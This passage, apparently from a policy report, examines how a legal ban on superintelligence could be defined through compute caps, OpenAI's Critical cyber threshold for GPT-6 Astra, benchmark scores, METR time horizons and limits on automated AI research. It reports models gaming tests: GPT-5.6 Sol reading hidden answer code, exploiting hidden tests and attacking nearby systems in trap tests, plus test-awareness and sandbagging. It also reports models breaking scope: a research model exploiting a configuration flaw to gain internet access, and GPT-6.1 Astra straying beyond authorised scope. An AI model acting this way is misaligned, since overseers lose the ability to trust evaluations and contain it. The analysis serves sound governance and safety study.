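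The reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgments, and the paper does not estimate when any of the fifteen developments will become decisive. Barnett concedes there are no clear "points of no return", so he argues that governments should act early. That argument supports his less burdensome recommendations, such as registering chips, building location checks into new ones and requiring developers to report what their models can do. It is weaker support for an immediate cap, which would impose most of the burden of a ban on people who are not yet convinced they need one.

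### A cap a thousand times higher

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of 10^27 operations on all the compute that goes into a model's output. No trained system had used that much when he wrote it. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would also have developers report models above 10^25 operations.

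He adds a speed limit, which the MIRI draft lacks. No AI system could run at more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. The limit covers connected networks as a whole, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing the work among thousands of copies of a permitted model. The limit is generous. If officials had counted the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident as one system, each agent could have used more than 80 H100s without exceeding it.

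Aguirre expects much of the enforcement to be built into the chips. A manufacturer could design them to connect only with approved partners, or to stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed their licence. Inspectors could also confirm a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages, since no signal travels faster than light.

A cap at 10^27 would not have affected any product on sale in 2025, but it provides much less protection against a dangerous model that needs less compute than expected. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms might require a lower limit or make it irrelevant. He thinks his caps could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is "quite low". To prevent that, he would rely on licensing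 and on strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Officials would then have to judge what a system can do, as they would under a capability test.

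## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

AI companies already judge their own models' capabilities using tests and written thresholds. OpenAI is the only developer to have declared that a model reached its highest threshold. It designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later.

### What Critical means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model would make an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical one could create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

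In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) The second is to work out a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack itself, when the user has specified only a broad goal.

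OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. It also committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself, so it would also decide when the halt could end.

The definition contains no numbers, so someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs the test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which top executives can accept or reject. A board committee oversees them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high". Astra reached that threshold about sixteen months after OpenAI published the 2025 version.

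### Four weeks from suspicion to release

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
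| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical ability | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training | Kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | Judged that the large run met new requirements | Restarted it |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | Declared the safeguards good enough for release |
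| 3 September | Began the release | Limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

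A defence lawyer could argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI prudently resolved that doubt against its own model, but it risked only a few weeks' delay. A company facing a permanent ban or prison sentences would have a strong reason to make the lawyer's argument.

OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer followed the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra took no part, and was not a result of the threshold. The August finding had a narrower effect, because some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements and went ahead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many other workloads were still paused on 18 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

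OpenAI therefore did not halt development completely. It kept its commitment if the new requirements met the framework's Critical standard, but the framework lets the company decide whether they did. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

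The threshold changed what customers received. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

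### Critical models become ordinary products

OpenAI's longest reported stop since then followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Both decisions responded to the models' behaviour, not to the framework's capability thresholds.

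Meanwhile, OpenAI kept releasing models at Critical, its highest danger level. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to selected customers. Twelve days later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both Critical, with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes Sol as the lighter model for everyday work. Sol costs developers $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of Astra's price, and went on sale within eleven weeks of the first Critical designation.

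A law that banned models at this threshold would have outlawed all four, though none of them is superintelligent. The threshold identifies a real danger, but only in one field. It would also miss a system that was mediocre at hacking but could gain power by other means, such as persuading or deceiving people.

### Companies that set, measure and revise the line

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and decided what followed from the results. It can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was described in its own text as "a living document", and the 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe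 harm and that it would handle the risk through other policies.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer can affect how strict the others are.

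Anthropic has gone further in revising its commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with this policy would therefore keep going in a close race, when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

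Anthropic also judges its own models against its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model can help a skilled team without enabling a new kind of weapon. But an outsider would struggle to say how much more help would have changed the verdict, and finding that the model had crossed CB-2 would have been expensive for Anthropic.

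In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The two companies' written commitments were a poor guide to their actions, since Anthropic paused after abandoning its pledge to do so and OpenAI continued some Astra work despite its commitment to halt.

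Some of this self-regulation now has legal force. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to connect its practices with Californian and European law. But a Californian developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so the state can only enforce thresholds that the company chooses.

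Amodei now wants legislation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he proposes having government agencies or licensed independent organisations test models. Outside testers would have less reason to favour a convenient answer, but they would face the same technical problems.

### One model, several scores

A test score depends partly on the software around the model, called the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that included OpenAI's own features. If a law set the limit at 80%, Astra's legality would depend on which harness was used. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score may be more relevant to safety, because a serious attacker would use the best software available. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must approximate such an attacker by using the strongest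 settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on the RemoteExploitBench test. GPT-6 Astra refused every task, even with the extra access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Astra's refusals are little evidence of what it could do if somebody removed its refusal training.

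Models can also recognise tests. In one experimental training run, the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the earlier model was already highly aware, sometimes without putting it into words. Testers who read only a model's written reasoning would therefore undercount it. A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework tells testers to work around this or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

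A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks with tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as evidence of better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its developers intend. That is plausible, but a model that had spotted the trap would also have held back.

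Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer could have scored as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. A fixed correction can't repair the benchmark, because the two faults shift scores in opposite directions and affect models differently.

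Even a well-made test becomes less useful as its answers spread. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the older ExploitBench, but on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 it ran code of its own choosing in 31.5% of attempts. Its training data may have included answers to the older test, but that need not explain the whole gap, because the newer flaws may also have been harder. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 53.5% on the newer flaws. A legal test would need a steady supply of new, secret problems of known difficulty, and someone would have to judge that difficulty each time.

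### Why failing a test proves so little

If a model breaks into a hardened browser during a test, it has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, instructions and attempts it was given. A tester who later finds a better method may get a different result from the same weights. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities.

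Chance adds to the problem. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate still consistent with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a tester fails 100 times in a row, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive failures. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and software can easily make that many. This calculation assumes that the attacker has no better tools than the tester.

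A passed test can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer. An evaluator can check for this by using a previously unknown flaw, as happened with Astra's zero-days. No check this simple can show that a model lacks an ability. In OpenAI's latest tests, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or successfully attacked a fully protected target. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not establish that none of them could.

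The burden of proof therefore affects how early officials can act. A law that required them to prove that a model was dangerous would not have let them act on Astra until about 1 September, whereas they could have acted on 7 August if the developer had to rule the danger out. Anthropic used the second approach in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. This works well for protections, which a company can add without stopping work. But as the trigger for a ban, it could forbid almost any strong general model, because developers can seldom prove that a model lacks an ability.

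### The model exists before the test

A developer can only test a model that it has already made. When OpenAI warned about Astra, which could break into a hardened browser, the model's weights were already on the company's computers and staff were using them. An order against release would have protected the public from customers who wanted to misuse the model, but it would not have prevented theft of the weights or harm from the model itself during further development. OpenAI itself lists harmful actions by the model as a danger even when no malicious user is involved.

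A test after training comes late for a ban on building superintelligence. The developer would break the ban during training and learn this only from the test result. Nobody could then verify that it had deleted every copy of the model.

Testing can itself cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. Better containment makes testing safer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had strengthened its containment once, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding the remaining gaps.

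### Testing during training

A developer can also test earlier, using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a checkpoint comes close to the threshold, the developer can stop before making the version that would cross it. OpenAI's framework already allows for testing checkpoints when forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A similar legal requirement could prevent the creation of at least some dangerous models.

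How well this works depends on how fast ability rises and how long the tests take. Suppose a model gains two points a week on some measure of danger, the developer saves a checkpoint every two weeks, and each evaluation lasts three weeks while training continues. The model could gain ten points after crossing the limit before the developer found out, so regulators would have to set the limit at least ten points below the level they feared. Pausing training during each evaluation would reduce the margin to four points, but the chips would be idle for three weeks out of every five.

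A careful assessment could realistically take three weeks, since OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a designation. Automated tests are faster but easier to get wrong. Tests may also underestimate a model fresh from pre-training, because it has not yet learned to use tools or carry out long tasks. Post-training can then bring out abilities that the tests missed.

### Forecasts from smaller models

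A developer could also train a series of small models, measure how their ability grows, and extrapolate to the large one before building it. This works well for some measures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's skill at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the report also gives a counterexample, a reasoning task on which models had done worse as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

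Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast, partly because small errors multiply. In the twenty-step cyberattack described earlier, if the model is forecast to succeed at each step between 93% and 97% of the time, its chance of completing the whole attack could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. Small models may also fail at every version of a hard task, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from.

OpenAI could anticipate its models' rising cyber capabilities from earlier releases, but only roughly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI began preparing as though every new model could reach High, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August 2026, it learned from tests of Astra itself that the model was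 likely Critical, only days before it told the public.

A forecast like that could justify security measures or an inspection before training starts. It would be a weak basis for a conviction, because experts would have to testify about the abilities of a model that does not exist. The American pathogen rules similarly require biologists to predict the result of an experiment. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, but the regulator's veto would apply to the release of the finished model.

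## Time horizons and automated AI research: autonomy as the trigger

A ban could also depend on how much an AI system can do without people. Much of the fear about superintelligence concerns systems that carry out long projects unsupervised, above all the research that produces better AI. METR, the nonprofit that reported on the Hugging Face breach, publishes the best-known measure of this ability, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Legislators could forbid companies from training any model with a horizon above, say, 40 hours, a normal working week.

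### How METR computes a time horizon

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The model then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each in the current version.

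METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is h / 4^(1/k).

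These two figures can be far apart. If k is 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 11 minutes. A law would have to specify which horizon it uses. An attacker who can try many times may need only a 50% chance of success, or much less, while a company that wants to put a model in charge of its payroll would care about the 99% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

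The term "time horizon" is also misleading for legal purposes, because it measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person 40 hours might therefore take a model a day or less.

| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
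| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to November 2025 come from METR's January 2026 table. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives METR's result for an early version of Mythos Preview. METR had not added any newer models to its chart by early September.

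*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about February 2027 at the slower rate, or in July 2026 at the faster one. The best models may already be over the limit, but nobody has a reliable measurement.

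### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 40-hour limit

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To enforce a 40-hour limit, someone would have to create tasks that take a professional a week or more, then pay people to do them. Three successful attempts at each of fifty such tasks would take at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, and the many failed attempts would add to that. Developers could afford this, but the regulator would need new tasks whenever the old ones leaked, and longer tasks as models improved.

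GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the scoring can matter even more than the tasks. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

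| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | No reliable range | Unlawful |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

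Each method can be defended. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how well a model does the assigned work. But for a regulator concerned about loss of control, extracting a hidden answer is evidence of a worrying skill, and a model should not get a safer score for doing it more often, as it would under METR's usual method. That method would also give a developer close to the limit a reason not to correct the cheating. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a defence lawyer could dispute the prompts too.

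Good-faith revisions to the method can also move a model across a line. METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with more tasks and different testing software, and GPT-5's figure rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. If a law had set the limit at three hours, the model would have become illegal without changing. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error. That is reassuring for a research programme, but a criminal court would have to decide whether the prosecution must prove that the whole interval lies above the limit. If so, a case over GPT-5.6 Sol would end in acquittal under two of the three methods, because both intervals start well below 40 hours.

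A regulator would also have to choose which kind of task to measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas like self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a horizon above 40 hours in programming and below one hour in another area. Averaging the two would hide the programming skill, which matters most for automated AI research. Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and software can grade the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

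Time horizons are even harder to apply to groups of agents. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. But a company could divide a project that might take people years among a thousand agents, each with a horizon below 40 hours, and the legal test would never apply to the project as a whole.

METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, rather than relying on the time horizon, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors and would not fully automate AI research. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. A time horizon is useful evidence for an expert making this kind of judgment, but it is much less suitable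 as a fixed limit enforced with prison sentences.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Anthony Aguirre would combine autonomy with generality and capability. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three. He uses AGI as the name for this combination, with the A standing for autonomous. A system that lacked one of the three would face milder rules.

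| Property that is missing | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full AGI | Strict liability, in some cases with personal criminal liability |
| High capability | A limited but trustworthy personal assistant | Ordinary liability for fault |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, without enhanced liability |
| Autonomy | A capable general system that largely cannot act independently | Ordinary liability for fault |

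Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Aguirre would make this liability joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could escape the stricter rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that the system had sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Judges could also halt an activity that endangered the public.

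Aguirre defends this approach by arguing that tools lacking one of the three properties would keep most of AI's value. That seems right for many uses. A doctor may want a system that covers all of medicine but leaves treatment decisions to her, a delivery company can use a self-driving van that can't answer questions about chemistry, and a lawyer can use a highly capable research assistant that never sends an email.

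But the commercial trend is toward more autonomy, as the advertised uses of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 show. Customers want autonomy because supervising the models takes the staff time they hoped to save.

The value they would lose depends on how often a person has to step in. Suppose an agent does a 40-hour task but must stop for approval after every ten minutes' worth of human work, and each approval takes two minutes. The supervisor spends eight hours on 240 decisions, so the business still saves 80% of the labour. But if the agent could have finished alone in eight hours, the approvals double the time to 16. A hospital might accept that delay, but a software company whose competitor skips the approvals would find it much harder to accept. Each company would therefore lose less under a rule that applied to everyone than it does through voluntary restraint.

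Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody writes software that passes its answers to other programs and returns the results. METR does this for every model it tests. If a company released the weights of a capable, general but passive model, customers could add autonomy in an afternoon. A definition based on the finished product would classify the model as safe until they did, while one based on what anyone could build with the weights would cover every capable general model.

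Aguirre writes that hard lines and definitions are "more difficult" for AGI, and he does not claim to have found a bright line. He relies on compute caps for superintelligence. He uses his three-part definition mostly to decide who pays for harm, and civil courts can work with vaguer terms than criminal courts can. No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the company, the court or the public, and Aguirre concedes that liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risks.

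### The point at which research no longer needs people

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same, is a better candidate for a natural line than any number on METR's scale. People limit the pace of research today because they sleep, take years to train, and only a few thousand of them work at the leading companies. If AI systems could do all of this work, the number of researchers would depend on the number of chips, and each better model could improve all of them at once.

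Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to recognise this boundary. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he distinguishes using AI as an aid to development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. Some members of Congress would go further and ban technology that lets AI systems improve themselves without people, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, which summarises a New York Times report. The Sanders and Casar bill addresses the same danger through its list of precursors. According to The Standard, it would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which on a broad reading might include any good programming model.

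A ban on AI improving itself without human help would affect almost none of today's products. It would also apply before superintelligence exists, since many people expect such self-improvement to produce it. Nobody would have to decide whether a system exceeded "most" people in "most" domains.

The companies' own measures suggest that they are still some way from the boundary but are moving towards it quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a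 few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is weaker reassurance than it seems. If AI does a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, who must still do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

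1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if AI did 26% of the research work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. So a company at Anthropic's level should not expect its research speed to double.

| Share of work done by AI | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Anthropic's index differs slightly from f in this formula, because leading a piece of work is different from doing all of it, and some tasks hold up a project more than others. But the calculation shows how progress could accelerate slowly at first and then suddenly. Going from 0% to 50% automation at most doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% can multiply it by ten. A regulator who waited for a clear acceleration might find that most of the automation had already happened.

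### Whether the loop sustains itself

Removing people from research would not by itself guarantee runaway progress, because new ideas may become harder to find as AI systems become better at finding them. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling in the efficiency of AI software doubles the amount of effective research that those chips can do. Suppose also that each further doubling in efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Every doubling then takes

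2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 2, each one takes about 71% as long. A first doubling that took six months would lead to a second in just over four and a third in three, and within 21 months the model predicts unlimited progress, which in reality would run into some physical limit first. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the same loop slows down. The two cases meet at r = 1.

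So even a fully automated laboratory could fall on either side of the line, and an inspector couldn't tell which from its staffing. Nobody knows r for frontier AI research with much confidence, and it may change as researchers use up the easier ideas. Experiments also need chips, so a large population of automated researchers could end up waiting for hardware. In the extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where compute limits capability, a loop confined to software would eventually stall, but one that also designed and bought more chips might continue.

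The change from human to automated research will probably be gradual as well. A company might first let AI write the code, then choose the experiments, then interpret the results, while people keep deciding which projects get the chips. OpenAI could truthfully claim that people still set its research priorities even if AI did everything else. The day the last human researcher stopped contributing would be a real boundary, but progress that day might be almost the same as the day before. The primitive streak in an embryo is a similar boundary. Parliament could set its limit on embryo research near the streak because embryologists knew roughly when to expect it, but nobody has watched an AI laboratory go through this change before.

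A company could also get around a ban on AI research conducted without human participation by having one employee press a button to approve each new training run. This would satisfy the law without slowing the automated research at all, unless the law specified what that employee must understand and be able to stop.

### Who could see it happen

Companies hold almost all the evidence about automation. Inspectors can count chips from purchase records, but they would need internal logs to learn whether the idea for an experiment came from a person or a model. Outsiders see better models when a company releases them, which may be months after the research that produced them, and a company that wanted to hide its progress could choose not to release the model.

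Even METR's access depends on the companies. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report and block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review, which it understood to be a check for trade secrets, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also pointed out that if future models misbehave less, they may have learned to evade detection. A traditional test before release cannot rule this out, so evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

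OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement that a model can meet in either of two ways. It can amount to a superhuman research scientist, or it can lead to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol met the threshold. The speed test is more clearly quantified, but it would come too late for a ban, because AI development would have to run at five times its 2024 speed for months before the company could confirm that the test was met. The superhuman scientist test could apply earlier, but it requires a judgment about what counts as superhuman, since there is no agreed way to measure research ability.

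Human oversight also gets harder to verify as the amount of work grows. A supervisor who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face breach would need 29 working weeks to read them. Supervisors would have to read a sample or have another AI system summarise the material, and an inspector would have to decide whether either method left a person in control. Models that recognise when somebody is testing them make verification harder still.

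### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His follow-up at the end of November proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to help develop the next frontier models, except in safety research. A qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI, regulators could also block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

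A waiting period is easier to check than the absence of people. An inspector has to find out when training ended and when the model first worked on its successors. Amodei would place outside evaluators in each company with access similar to an employee's. But the wait applies only to a model that is "much more capable", so somebody still has to measure capability. A company could release many small improvements and argue that none of them qualified. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait.

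Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. He considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after full self-improvement begins. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. The longer delay could matter a great deal if researchers used the time well, but the rule would postpone new generations without forbidding any.

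Amodei intends that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei assumes, without arguing for it, that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, delaying each generation only postpones the unacceptable risks.

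David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes an opposing criticism. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes him calling the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, which answers much of this objection, but legislators would then have to define a frontier developer.

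### The SAFE AI Act

The most detailed attempt to write a limit on AI self-improvement into American law is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026, and Beyer invited experts to comment on it. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, but it is not yet a formal bill.

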